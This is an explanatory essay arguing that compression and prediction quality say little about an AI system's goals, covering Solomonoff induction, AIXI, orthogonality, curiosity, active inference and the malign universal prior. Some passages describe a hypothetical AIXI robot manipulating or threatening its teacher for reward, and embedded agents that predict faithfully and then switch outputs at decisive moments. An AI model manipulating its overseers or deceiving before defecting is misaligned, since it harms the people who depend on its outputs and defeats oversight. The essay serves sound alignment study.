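# Why compression arguments say little about an AI system's goals and motivations

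## What a compression argument shows, and what a goal is

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Predicting text well is mathematically the same task as compressing it well, which means storing it in few bits without losing any of it. Researchers use this equivalence to explain why models trained only to predict text contain so much information about the world. In a compression argument, someone concludes that a system is or will become capable because it compresses its data well.

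It is much less clear whether a compression argument shows anything about what the system will try to do. That depends on what the number of bits measures and on what it would mean for a machine to have a goal.

### From probabilities to bits

Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, links prediction to compression. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one for each possible next token, each as wide as the probability the model assigns to that token. It keeps the slice for the token that comes next, divides that slice in the same way for the following token, and repeats this to the end of the text. The width of the final slice is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the text. To store the text, the encoder records a binary fraction inside the final slice. A decoder with the same model can retrace the divisions and recover every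 token.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) works through the four-letter message AIXI. Its toy model gives the first letter a probability of 0.45, so the slice runs from 0 to 0.45. The model gives the second letter a probability of 0.6, which narrows the slice to between 0.09 and 0.36. After the last two letters, seven binary digits are enough to identify the message.

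A slice of width $w$ takes about $-\log_2 w$ bits to identify. The width is the product of the token probabilities, and logarithms turn products into sums, so a token to which the model gave probability $q$ adds about $-\log_2 q$ bits. A token with probability 0.9 adds 0.15 bits, one with probability 0.5 adds 1 bit, and one with probability 0.01 adds 6.6 bits. Rounding adds a bit or two for the whole message. The total is the code length of the text, the number of bits needed to store it with the help of the model.

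Now average over all the texts that might turn up. Write $r$ for the true distribution of text and $s$ for the model's distribution. The expected code length is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim r}[-\log_2 s(x)] = H(r) + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,s).$$

The first term, $H(r)$, is the entropy of the text, the average number of bits that even a perfect model needs because people's writing is partly unpredictable. The second is the KL divergence, the extra bits needed to code data from one distribution with a code built for another. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Suppose one word follows a certain phrase nine times in ten and a second word follows it the rest of the time. A perfect model needs 0.47 bits on average to code the next word. A model that rates the two words equally likely needs 1 bit, and the difference of 0.53 bits is the KL divergence. Since no model can change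 the entropy, all improvement comes from reducing the second term.

The left-hand side of that equation, averaged per token, is the prediction loss (cross-entropy) that developers minimize when they train a language model on text. Delétang and colleagues can therefore describe ordinary training as having a maximum-compression objective.

The equivalence also works in reverse, since any compressor becomes a predictor if we give each text a probability of 2 to the power of minus its compressed length. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip, an everyday file compressor, and used it to fill in the missing halves of images. The results were mostly noise. Still, gzip is a predictor in the full mathematical sense, and nobody attributes goals to it. More importantly for language models, Delétang and colleagues also caution that a good compression rate doesn't strongly guarantee good generated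 samples, because small errors build up once a model's own output becomes its input. So even the step from scoring text to producing it goes beyond what the equivalence covers.

### From compression to capability

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, set out the argument from compression to capability in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* describes compression as the talk's core concept. Sutskever began by asking why training a model to predict the next token should help with what the developer cares about, such as answering questions. When a model learns from labelled examples, theory guarantees that it will do well on new examples of the same kind if it fits enough examples relative to its size. Learning from raw text has no such guarantee.

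Sutskever answers with a thought experiment about joining two files, X and Y, and compressing the result. A good enough compressor will use patterns in X to shorten its code for Y, so the joint code should be no longer than the two separate codes combined, and the saving measures the structure the files share. If X holds English sentences, Y holds French ones, and a simple rule translates one language into the other, a compressor saves bits by finding that rule. Now suppose X is a large body of raw text and Y is the task someone cares about. A compressor that is as good as possible on both has extracted from X everything that could help with Y.

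The ideal case uses Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of universal induction uses the same measure of simplicity. The structure shared by $X$ and $Y$ is then roughly $K(X) + K(Y) - K(X,Y)$. No practical compressor can beat $K$ by more than the length of the compressor's own code, which is a constant, because a program can always contain the compressor and run it. But no algorithm can compute $K$. Sutskever applied the ideal to real systems by analogy, treating a neural network as a small computer and training as a search over the programs it could run, with bigger networks coming closer to the ideal.

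Sutskever acknowledged that the last step is loose and that one can explain how GPT models behave without it. For support he pointed to a 2020 OpenAI experiment on images, in which a simple classifier could recognise objects more accurately from the internal activations of models that were better at predicting the next pixel. I find the ideal version's guarantee more telling. It is a bound on regret, meaning that nobody with a better compressor could have got more help with Y out of X. The argument takes Y as given, so someone still has to choose it.

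In the same year, Delétang and colleagues measured how well Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters trained mostly on text, could compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, photographs and recorded speech. According to their abstract, it compressed patches of ImageNet photographs to 43.4% of their raw size and LibriSpeech recordings to 16.4%, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG and 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. (The results table in the same version gives 48.0% and 21.0% for Chinchilla, which doesn't change the ranking.) The model's weights did not change during the test, so it must have picked up the regularities of each image or recording from the part it had already processed. Small networks that the team trained only on Wikipedia could not do this, and their compressed photographs were about twice the size of the originals.

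Decoding Chinchilla's compressed data also requires the model, whose 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. With the model included, the compressed version of a gigabyte is about 140 times larger than the original. The result is good evidence that the model finds patterns in unfamiliar data, but it does little to show that the model is a short description of anything.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. They measured how many bits per character 31 public models needed to encode recent web pages, code and mathematics papers, and compared the results with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, coding and mathematics. Scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.93 overall and about −0.95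 within each area. The correlation was weaker when the text did not match the task, for instance when the team compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages.

"Intelligence" in that title means an average benchmark score. Huang and colleagues justify this with a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. In their experiment, however, the test question always supplies the goal, so a high score shows that a model can pursue a goal someone gives it.

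The models in both studies are long out of date. Later researchers tend to take the compression view as a starting point. *Information Abundance Paradox* (Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi, 2026), for example, assumes it to study which regularities a model stores in its weights and which it gets from its input. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), restated the argument in a strong form in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, writing that most other methods in modern AI use an intelligence that comes from training a compressor.

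### Pretraining and what comes after

Compression arguments are about the pretraining stage. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text, compare its probabilities with the token that came next, and adjust the weights so that this token would take fewer bits to encode. The model's predictions have no effect on which text it sees next. The result is a base model, which will continue a recipe as readily as a court judgment or a quarrel on a forum. It can also portray characters with traits and aims, known as personas. Some research from 2025 and 2026 traces the goals of AI assistants to these personas.

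Post-training is everything that developers do to a base model to make it an assistant or agent. In part of it, they write or collect conversations in which an assistant responds well and train the network to predict them, using the same loss as before on a much narrower kind of text. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction for mathematicians, also lists training on human preferences and "character training", which shapes a model's personality and values. Huang and colleagues left post-trained models out of their study, reasoning that these models no longer predict arbitrary text and so are no longer general-purpose compressors.

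Reinforcement learning (RL) is the part of post-training that uses rewards. The model produces an output, such as a proof or a series of actions on a computer, and a grader scores it. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. Training then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The training data therefore comes from the model's own behaviour, and a token can become more likely because of what it led to a thousand tokens later, even if no person would have written it there.

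A recent exchange between two AI companies shows how much of this the prediction loss leaves out. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, the exponential of the loss, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI*, reports that Pachocki put log-perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and under 0.8 for recent models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on RL at all.

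Kaplan's numbers, tabulated in Japanese in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), show a gap between loss and capability. Three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149). For models with downloadable weights, Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that capability at a fixed base-model perplexity rises about half as fast as the best such models improve overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models.

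These figures concern ability, and we can't infer a model's aims from them. But they are indirectly relevant, because RL is also the stage when, as Kaplan describes it, models learn to be helpful, honest and harmless. A model's pretraining loss is the same whether that training goes well, goes badly or never happens.

### Predictors, agents and goals

Suppose someone asks a system how likely a bank is to fail, and will publish the answer. A predictor outputs probabilities without choosing them for their effects, so its answer reflects the bank's condition as far as it can be inferred from the data. An agent chooses outputs for the outcomes it expects them to cause. It might answer "90%" because publishing that forecast would start a run on the bank and make it come true, or "1%" to keep depositors calm. An agent's goal is the outcome or standard it uses to choose among its options, which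 here is an accurate forecasting record if it answers "90%" and calm depositors if it answers "1%".

A policy is a weaker notion. It is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A language model with a procedure for sampling tokens from its probabilities has a policy, since it takes in text and outputs a token. A thermostat has one too. Whether either is an agent depends on how it produces its output, and a single output, such as "90%", may not help us decide.

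Levine divides the standard economic model of an agent into three parts: a world-model, which describes how observations arise and how actions change things; a belief about the present state of the world; and a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to each possible course of events. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected $u$. One can replace $u$ without changing the world-model. Levine's example is a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal.

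A second picture, active inference, comes from neuroscience and expresses both goals and predictions as probability distributions. The goal is a distribution $g$ over observations, and the agent acts to make its observations have low surprise, $-\log g(x)$, which is formally a code length. A creature whose $g$ is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. (Levine calls such a system an "active predictor"; in the terms used here it is an agent.) Goals and compression are therefore formally related, but $g$ is separate from the distribution the creature uses to predict. If the creature's own predictions replaced $g$, Levine notes, minimizing expected surprise would send it to the most predictable place it could find, a dark and quiet room. The usual remedies are a separate $g$ and a term that rewards gaining information.

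Researchers still dispute what it takes for a machine to have a goal. One view is that only the people who operate the software have goals. Levine accepts this for calculators and compilers, but finds it increasingly useful to treat AI agents as the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed, by attributing to them the goals and beliefs that best predict their behaviour. On this account, agency comes in degrees. If a thermostat's output is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep cooling a room it was built to warm. A system that still reached the target temperature after such rewiring could more plausibly be said to pursue it. Levine thinks a precise definition of "goal" is still missing.

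Even with a definition of a goal, behaviour alone would not show which goal a system has, because the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a world-model. A drone that sets a pizza down on a motorway may have a harmless goal and a bad map, or a malicious goal and an accurate map. The reward used in training may not be the system's goal either. Levine cites experiments in which systems trained by RL pursued something other than their reward once circumstances changed.

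Suppose we build two systems on the same base model. Each draws a hundred continuations of a letter to a voter. One sends the continuation most likely to get the voter to the polls, and the other sends the one most likely to keep the voter at home. Because the systems share the underlying model's probabilities, they have the same code length for any given text, but their goals are opposite. Code length and goals could still be loosely connected, since training for short codes might favour some internal mechanisms over others, and some goals might be simpler to encode than others. But code length scores a probability distribution, so it is weak evidence of what a system built on that distribution will pursue.

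## 1964 to 2012: formal theories in which prediction and goals are separate parts

Mathematicians first described an ideal predictor and then built an ideal agent around it. The equations for the agent include a goal, which the predictor doesn't supply.

### Solomonoff's mixture of programs

The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 does not determine its next number. Most people would answer 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k = 1$ to $4$, and it gives 58 next. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) uses this example to show that prediction needs a rule for choosing among explanations that fit the data equally well. The usual rule is Occam's razor, which is to prefer the simplest explanation.

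Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, made this rule exact by measuring simplicity in the length of computer programs. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, an idealised computer that can run any program, and feed it random bits from a fair coin. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, writes the probability that its output begins with the string $x$ as

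$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The sum runs over programs $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits. Every extra bit halves a program's weight. To predict the next symbol, we divide the probability of the string with that symbol added by the probability of the string so far. Suppose only two programs still fit the data, one of 10 bits and one of 13, and they output different next symbols. The shorter one has eight times the weight, so the mixture gives its symbol a probability of 8/9.

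This predictor is also an ideal compressor. The sum includes the shortest program for $x$, so $\xi(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(x)}$. The code length of $x$ under the mixture is therefore at most $K(x)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$. According to Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), the difference between the two grows no faster than the logarithm of the length of $x$.

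The 1964 paper contained few rigorous results, but in 1978 Solomonoff proved that the mixture learns any computable pattern. Let $\mu$ be the true distribution of a sequence of bits. If some program can compute $\mu$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(\xi(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\;\le\;\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)+\text{constant}.$$

The left-hand side is the sum of the squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones over an infinite sequence. If the shortest program for $\mu$ has 1,000 bits, the sum is at most about 347 plus the constant. An infinite sum of squares is finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

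Hutter extends the guarantee to decisions. Suppose someone assigns a loss between 0 and 1 to each combination of choice and outcome, such as carrying an umbrella on a dry day or getting wet on a rainy one. A forecaster who uses $\xi$ to minimize expected loss will do almost as well as one who knows $\mu$, and the average difference over $n$ decisions shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. This holds for every such assignment of losses, so people who disagree about how bad it is to carry an umbrella or get wet can use the same mixture. Nothing in the mixture determines which losses to use.

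No algorithm can compute the mixture exactly, just as none can compute $K$. The mixture also cannot act on the sequence it predicts. However, some of the programs in the sum may simulate worlds that contain agents, a complication that became important from 2016.

### AIXI

Marcus Hutter built an agent, AIXI, around this predictor. AIXI and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, together with a number $r_k$, the reward. This continues until a final cycle $m$. In the one-line version from Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, with a label under each part, the next action is

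$$a_k := \underbrace{\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}}_{\text{maximization over actions}}\;\underbrace{[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]}_{\text{reward sum}}\;\underbrace{\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}}_{\text{mixture that predicts}}.$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each program $q$ is a possible environment, which takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. Shorter programs get more weight, as before, and programs that contradict the history so far are excluded. The weighted mixture of programs gives a probability to every future under every series of actions. The bracket adds up the rewards in each future. The part on the left averages that total over what the environment might return and selects the action with the highest average. Averaging and maximizing alternate because the agent will see the result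 of one action before it chooses the next.

AIXI receives the reward and the observation through the same channel, and Hutter's 2003 paper treats the two as a single input. The mixture therefore has to predict rewards along with everything else, and an unexpected reward takes extra bits to encode, just as an unexpected image does. The mixture alone could predict very accurately that pressing a lever will bring a reward of 1, but it would never press the lever, because it has no mechanism for choosing. The reward becomes a goal only because the agent chooses actions to maximize the total reward.

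Hutter introduces the reward as a design decision. At first, the agent and the environment are two machines that exchange symbols symmetrically. Hutter then breaks the symmetry by dividing the agent's input into observation and reward. He reasons that people will eventually be the environment and will want to dictate what is good and what is wrong.

Suppose an agent can go left or right, and its predictor has learned that left leads to outcome A with probability 0.8 and right leads to A with probability 0.2. If the agent scores +1 for A and −1 otherwise, left is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average and right is worth −0.6, so it goes left. An agent with the opposite scores goes right. Both agents use the same predictor, which assigns the same code length to any record of moves and outcomes. If each agent encodes only its own experience, the average is still 0.72 bits per outcome for both, because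 80:20 and 20:80 splits are equally unpredictable.

Putting the score into the data doesn't change this. Suppose the environment prints +1 when A occurs and −1 when it doesn't. The predictor learns to expect these numbers, which add no bits because the outcome determines them. An agent that maximizes their sum still goes left, and one that minimizes it still goes right. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a full-scale version of the minimizer, called AIXI's "twin sister", which has the same mixture as AIXI but seeks the lowest expected reward.

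AIXI is not computable either, but researchers have built approximations that separate prediction from goals in the same way. In his 2012 overview, Hutter singles out MC-AIXI-CTW. Its predictor comes from work on data compression, and its planner from a search algorithm that had done well at the board game Go. It learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. The compressor learned how each game responds to moves, and the rewards determined what counted as playing well.

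The overview also describes a hypothetical humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward depends partly on its battery level and partly on a teacher. At first the robot would need the teacher's guidance to avoid running out of power. Later it might manipulate or threaten the teacher to get more reward, because the equation sums the rewards received regardless of what the teacher meant by them.

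*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a recent restatement of the theory, describes AIXI's prior as covering reward functions as well as environments, so simpler reward functions start out exponentially more likely. The prior affects only AIXI's initial guess about what will bring reward. Experience can change that guess, but not AIXI's goal of maximizing reward. If experience shows that a complicated task brings more reward than a simple one, AIXI will pursue the complicated task.

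### Universal intelligence and the choice of machine

Legg and Hutter used the same ingredients to put a number on the ability to achieve goals in many environments. The score of an agent with policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. Simple environments count for more. Deep Blue, IBM's championship-level chess computer, scores very low because it fails in almost every environment except chess.

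Legg and Hutter considered whether something might be intelligent without having a goal, but set the possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence. In their framework, every agent has the same narrow aim of collecting reward. The environment determines what that requires, so a complete description of the environment also specifies the task.

AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure of intelligence, and a reward-minimizing version of it has the lowest, although both use the same mixture and so compress equally well. Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low is exactly as hard as scoring very high. The score measures how well an agent uses its predictions to obtain reward, so even here compression is only one component.

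*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor to justify weighting by simplicity. The weighting also has a technical problem, because program length depends on the reference machine $U$. A pattern that takes ten bits to program on one machine may take fifty on another. This hardly matters for pure prediction. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed translation program, so changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Hutter noted in 2003 that no acting agent can have guarantees this strong, and Leike and Hutter later showed that an agent can perform very badly under some choices of machine.

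Leike and Hutter's most striking construction, the "dogmatic prior", can be built for any computable policy, however foolish. It adds an environment that behaves just like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. The prior gives this environment a weight of ½ and the ordinary mixture a weight of only $\varepsilon/2$, for some small number $\varepsilon$. An agent that follows the policy never finds evidence against the added environment, because that environment and the ordinary mixture agree about everything the agent observes. AIXI will therefore keep following the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, it could go on getting one bit in three right when random guessing would get one in two.

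The change in code length is tiny. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the dogmatic mixture needs less than one extra bit to encode everything the agent sees while it obeys, and at most eight extra bits for any other history. The dogmatic AIXI still maximizes expected reward, so two compressors of nearly equal quality can lead to completely different behaviour even when the goal is the same. This happens because they differ in what they predict about actions that the agent never tries.

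These machines are deliberate worst cases, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. But the one attempt they describe to define a natural machine failed. With a suitably chosen machine, even a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only relative to a chosen machine.

### The orthogonality thesis

AIXI is a single design, but the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) defends in *The Superintelligent Will*, covers minds in general. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A superintelligent machine could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for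 some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for a very complicated goal, for instance, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis draws support from David Hume's theory of motivation, which holds that a belief cannot move someone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, learning more about the world cannot by itself give an agent a new final goal. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* presents the thesis as a narrower version of Hume's view that reason and morality are independent.

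The main philosophical objection is that some beliefs might motivate by themselves. If there are objective moral truths, and anyone who fully understands one is moved to act on it, then a sufficiently intelligent mind might discover these truths and acquire the corresponding goals. Compression would then matter a great deal for motives, since a good enough model of the world might have to include the moral truths.

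Bostrom replies that the thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override such beliefs, or might become highly intelligent without ever forming them. It might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire. This last suggestion seems the weakest to me, because reasoning about means and ends appears to require something that works like a desire. Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from a fuller sense of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on a Tuesday. This may be irrational, but the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning.

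*The domain of orthogonality* disputes this defence and argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the combinations of goals and intelligence. The disagreement is about whether an agent could be unsurpassed at prediction and planning yet fail to understand a moral truth in the way that motivates. AIXI's twin supports Bostrom's side, since it has the same capacity to learn as AIXI and the opposite aim. A defender of the objection can answer that neither understands anything in the relevant sense, and the mathematics can't settle whether they do.

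The thesis is only about what is possible, so it leaves open whether a particular training method usually produces a particular kind of goal. Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and keeping their final goals unchanged. Evidence that a system is capable can therefore support some predictions about its behavior, if it already has a final goal.

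### Curiosity as progress in compression

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, gives compression a much more direct role in motivation. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores its whole history of actions and inputs, keeps trying to compress it, and gets a reward whenever the compressor improves. In its simplest form the reward is

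$$r_{\text{int}}(t+1) = C\big(p(t),\,h(\le t+1)\big) - C\big(p(t+1),\,h(\le t+1)\big),$$

where $h(\le t+1)$ is the history up to time $t+1$, $p(t)$ and $p(t+1)$ are the old and new compressors, and $C$ is the number of bits a compressor needs for that history. If the old compressor needs 10,000 bits and the new one needs 9,400, the reward is 600. If the compressor then stops improving, the reward falls to zero, even though compression is as good as it has ever been.

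Because its reward depends on progress, this agent would leave a dark room, where it has nothing more to learn, and turn away from a screen of random noise, where it could never learn anything. It would look for patterns it can learn but hasn't yet. Schmidhuber explains scientific discovery in these terms, since Newton's law of gravity saves many bits in a record of falling apples, and he extends the account to art, music and jokes. In the left-or-right example, the agent would try both directions until its estimates of 0.8 and 0.2 stopped improving, and would then have no reason to prefer either.

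Schmidhuber defends the drive on the grounds that past regularities usually help in predicting the future, so any system with future goals should want to compress its history. In this argument, compression is a means to goals the system already has. Schmidhuber accepts that a universal agent such as AIXI could find out whether curiosity is useful. But he argues that a machine with limited computing power and rare rewards would waste too much time finding this out, so the drive "should be prewired".

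Leike and Hutter's results give another reason to build in a drive to explore. AIXI under a dogmatic prior predicts its own experience well and maximizes expected reward, yet it never explores. They note that adding an exploration component, similar to the drive in knowledge-seeking agents, can alleviate the problem.

Schmidhuber's design has a compressor, a measure of its progress, and a controller that learns to maximize reward. We can test whether compression is the source of the motive by changing the reward and leaving the compressor alone. If we swap the two terms in the reward formula, the controller will avoid anything that could improve the compressor, and the dark room becomes a good place to stay. So the agent's goal is about compression, but only because a designer chose to reward it. With that reward in place, the state of the compressor does help predict what the agent will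 look for next, which is more than we can get from the usual compression argument. Pretraining a language model involves no such reward.

### Expectations that work as goals

In the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference, an agent acts to keep its surprise low. The theory appears to do without rewards. In *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, including Friston, start from the fact that a living thing has to keep its body within certain bounds. They argue that over the long run this means keeping its average surprise low, either by improving its predictions or by acting to make the world match them.

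The dark room is a more serious problem for this theory than for Schmidhuber's. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues, in a passage quoted in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, that anyone who really wanted to reduce surprise would stay in the room. Friston's defenders reply that surprise is always relative to a model. A human's model does not include long spells of darkness and starvation, so the dark room is very surprising in the technical sense, even if each moment in it is predictable. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might expect to spend long periods in such a place.

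This reply answers the objection, but it does so by putting the goal into the model. Schwartenbeck and colleagues make the arrangement explicit in their formula for the value of a policy. Write $p_\pi$ for the outcomes that the agent predicts if it follows policy $\pi$, and $g$ for its prior expectations about where it will end up. The value is

$$-\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,g) = H(p_\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\pi}[\ln g(x)].$$

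The second term favours outcomes that are likely under $g$, and serves as expected utility. The first term favours policies that could lead to many different outcomes. An ordinary utility maximizer needs an extra bonus to value variety for itself, whereas here that value follows from the formula. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that this may explain why people like variety more in chocolate bars than in cars, since choosing between chocolate bars makes less difference to utility.

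Schwartenbeck and colleagues specify that these goal priors are fixed and don't depend on sensory input. If compression were the source of the goal, $g$ would instead be the distribution that best encodes the agent's experience. For example, if an animal has been cold on nine days out of ten, the best code for its history gives cold a probability of 0.9 and uses an average of 0.47 bits per day. If its goal prior gives warmth a probability of 0.9, encoding the same history with that prior takes about 3 bits per day. An active-inference agent keeps this goal prior and looks for shelter, whereas a compressor would switch to the first distribution to shorten the code.

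Defenders of Friston's theory can fairly answer that this prior has a natural origin. Schwartenbeck and colleagues trace some expectations, such as an aversion to dehydration, to natural selection and others to learning from experience. This is a plausible account of where evolved creatures get their preferences, and it puts goals and predictions on a single scale. But selection favours whatever helps animals survive and reproduce, and a short code for their sensations is useful only insofar as it does that. The theory also works without preferences. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* describes a form of active inference in which the agent has none and seeks only an accurate picture of what causes its sensations.

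Writing an agent's goals as code lengths does not restrict them either. When there are finitely many outcomes, we can turn any score $u$ into a goal prior by making $g$ proportional to $e^{u}$. The agent that scored +1 for A and −1 otherwise gets a goal prior of 0.88 on A, and the agent with the opposite scores gets 0.12. For the first agent, going left leaves a KL divergence of 0.04 bits and going right leaves 1.77 bits, so it goes left. For the second, the two figures are swapped and it goes right, although both agents still predict that going left leads to A eight times in ten.

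## 2016 to 2019: arguments that a predictor could come to contain an optimizer

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in a blog post that agents simulated by some of the programs in Solomonoff's mixture could take control of its predictions. By 2019, researchers had also described how a predictor might steer the events it forecasts, and how a neural network might learn to run a search with an objective that nobody chose.

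### Agents inside the universal prior

Christiano's argument concerns the universal prior, the weights that Solomonoff's mixture gives to programs before any data arrives. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets it out step by step. The prior depends on a program's length but not its running time. Suppose we use the mixture to predict what a person will type next. One program that fits the data simulates our universe and outputs what the person types. Another simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

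A program that generates a universe can be very short. Xu guesses that about 16 bytes could hold the rules of Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off), a starting pattern that gives rise to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading out one cell. Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a program that generates a universe with agents in it.

The inhabitants of such a universe might discover that their physics is simple. They could then infer that a program simulating them has a lot of weight in the mixture, so its output will affect anyone who relies on the mixture. If they care about other universes, they have a reason to exploit this. They would look for places where someone is using the mixture to make an important decision, and make the readable part of their own universe match the data seen there. The program would keep its weight as long as the match held,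 while less accurate programs lost theirs. When the decision came, the inhabitants would change the output to serve their own goals.

Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then switches need not be longer than one that just predicts correctly. The program contains only the physics, the starting pattern and the reading instruction. The inhabitants decide to switch, so nobody has to write the switch into the program.

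The inhabitants may even need fewer bits than an honest program, which has to specify which universe, planet and sensor the data comes from. They can work out much of this because they care only about places where their influence would matter. Xu suggests that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring everything else, they can raise the probability they give to the relevant data by a factor of between a billion and a trillion, which saves them 30 to 40 bits. If this left them 10 bits ahead of the best honest program, they would have 1,024 times its weight.

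Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't rule this out, because it limits only the total squared error over the whole sequence. In the earlier 1,000-bit example, that limit is about 347 plus a constant. A completely confident mistake adds 1 to the total, so the theorem allows hundreds of them, and some could fall on the days that matter most. A program that prints one definite sequence can cause only one error, because a wrong symbol removes it from the mixture for good, but there may be many such programs.

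If the argument works, an ideal compressor contains agents with goals. But those goals come from the history of life in some other universe, and the agents predict our data accurately only because doing so helps them achieve those goals. Knowing how well the compressor compresses data would not tell us what the agents want.

### Objections from computing cost

*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* argues that the inhabitants could not know which part of their universe the program prints, because the output has no effect on anything they can observe. Even a small machine might have $3^{80}$ equally likely output rules, and intelligence would not help anyone guess among them. Christiano replies in the comments that a rule for reading out one particular camera on Earth is also long and arbitrary. A civilization could write its message in many places at once, such as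 the highest-energy events in its universe, and only some of those places would need to be easier to specify than the camera.

The simulations would also take an enormous amount of computing power, which the inhabitants might prefer to use for something else. Xu treats this as an empirical question and notes that they could use the same computation for many target universes.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, raises a more basic problem. No algorithm can compute the universal prior, so the inhabitants of a computable universe can't simulate anyone who uses it. They can influence this prior, but they can't reason about its use well enough to benefit. At best they can study people who use a practical substitute, which has to finish in reasonable time and would therefore favour fast programs. A program that simulates a whole universe,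 including irrelevant galaxies, is extremely slow, so the inhabitants can't influence the practical methods they are able to study.

A commenter on that post replies that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. The commenter accepts that a predictor should be safe if it makes the best possible use of its computing power, because no program inside it could find a better way to predict. But real predictors are less efficient, so they might still find and adopt a more efficient algorithm that has aims of its own.

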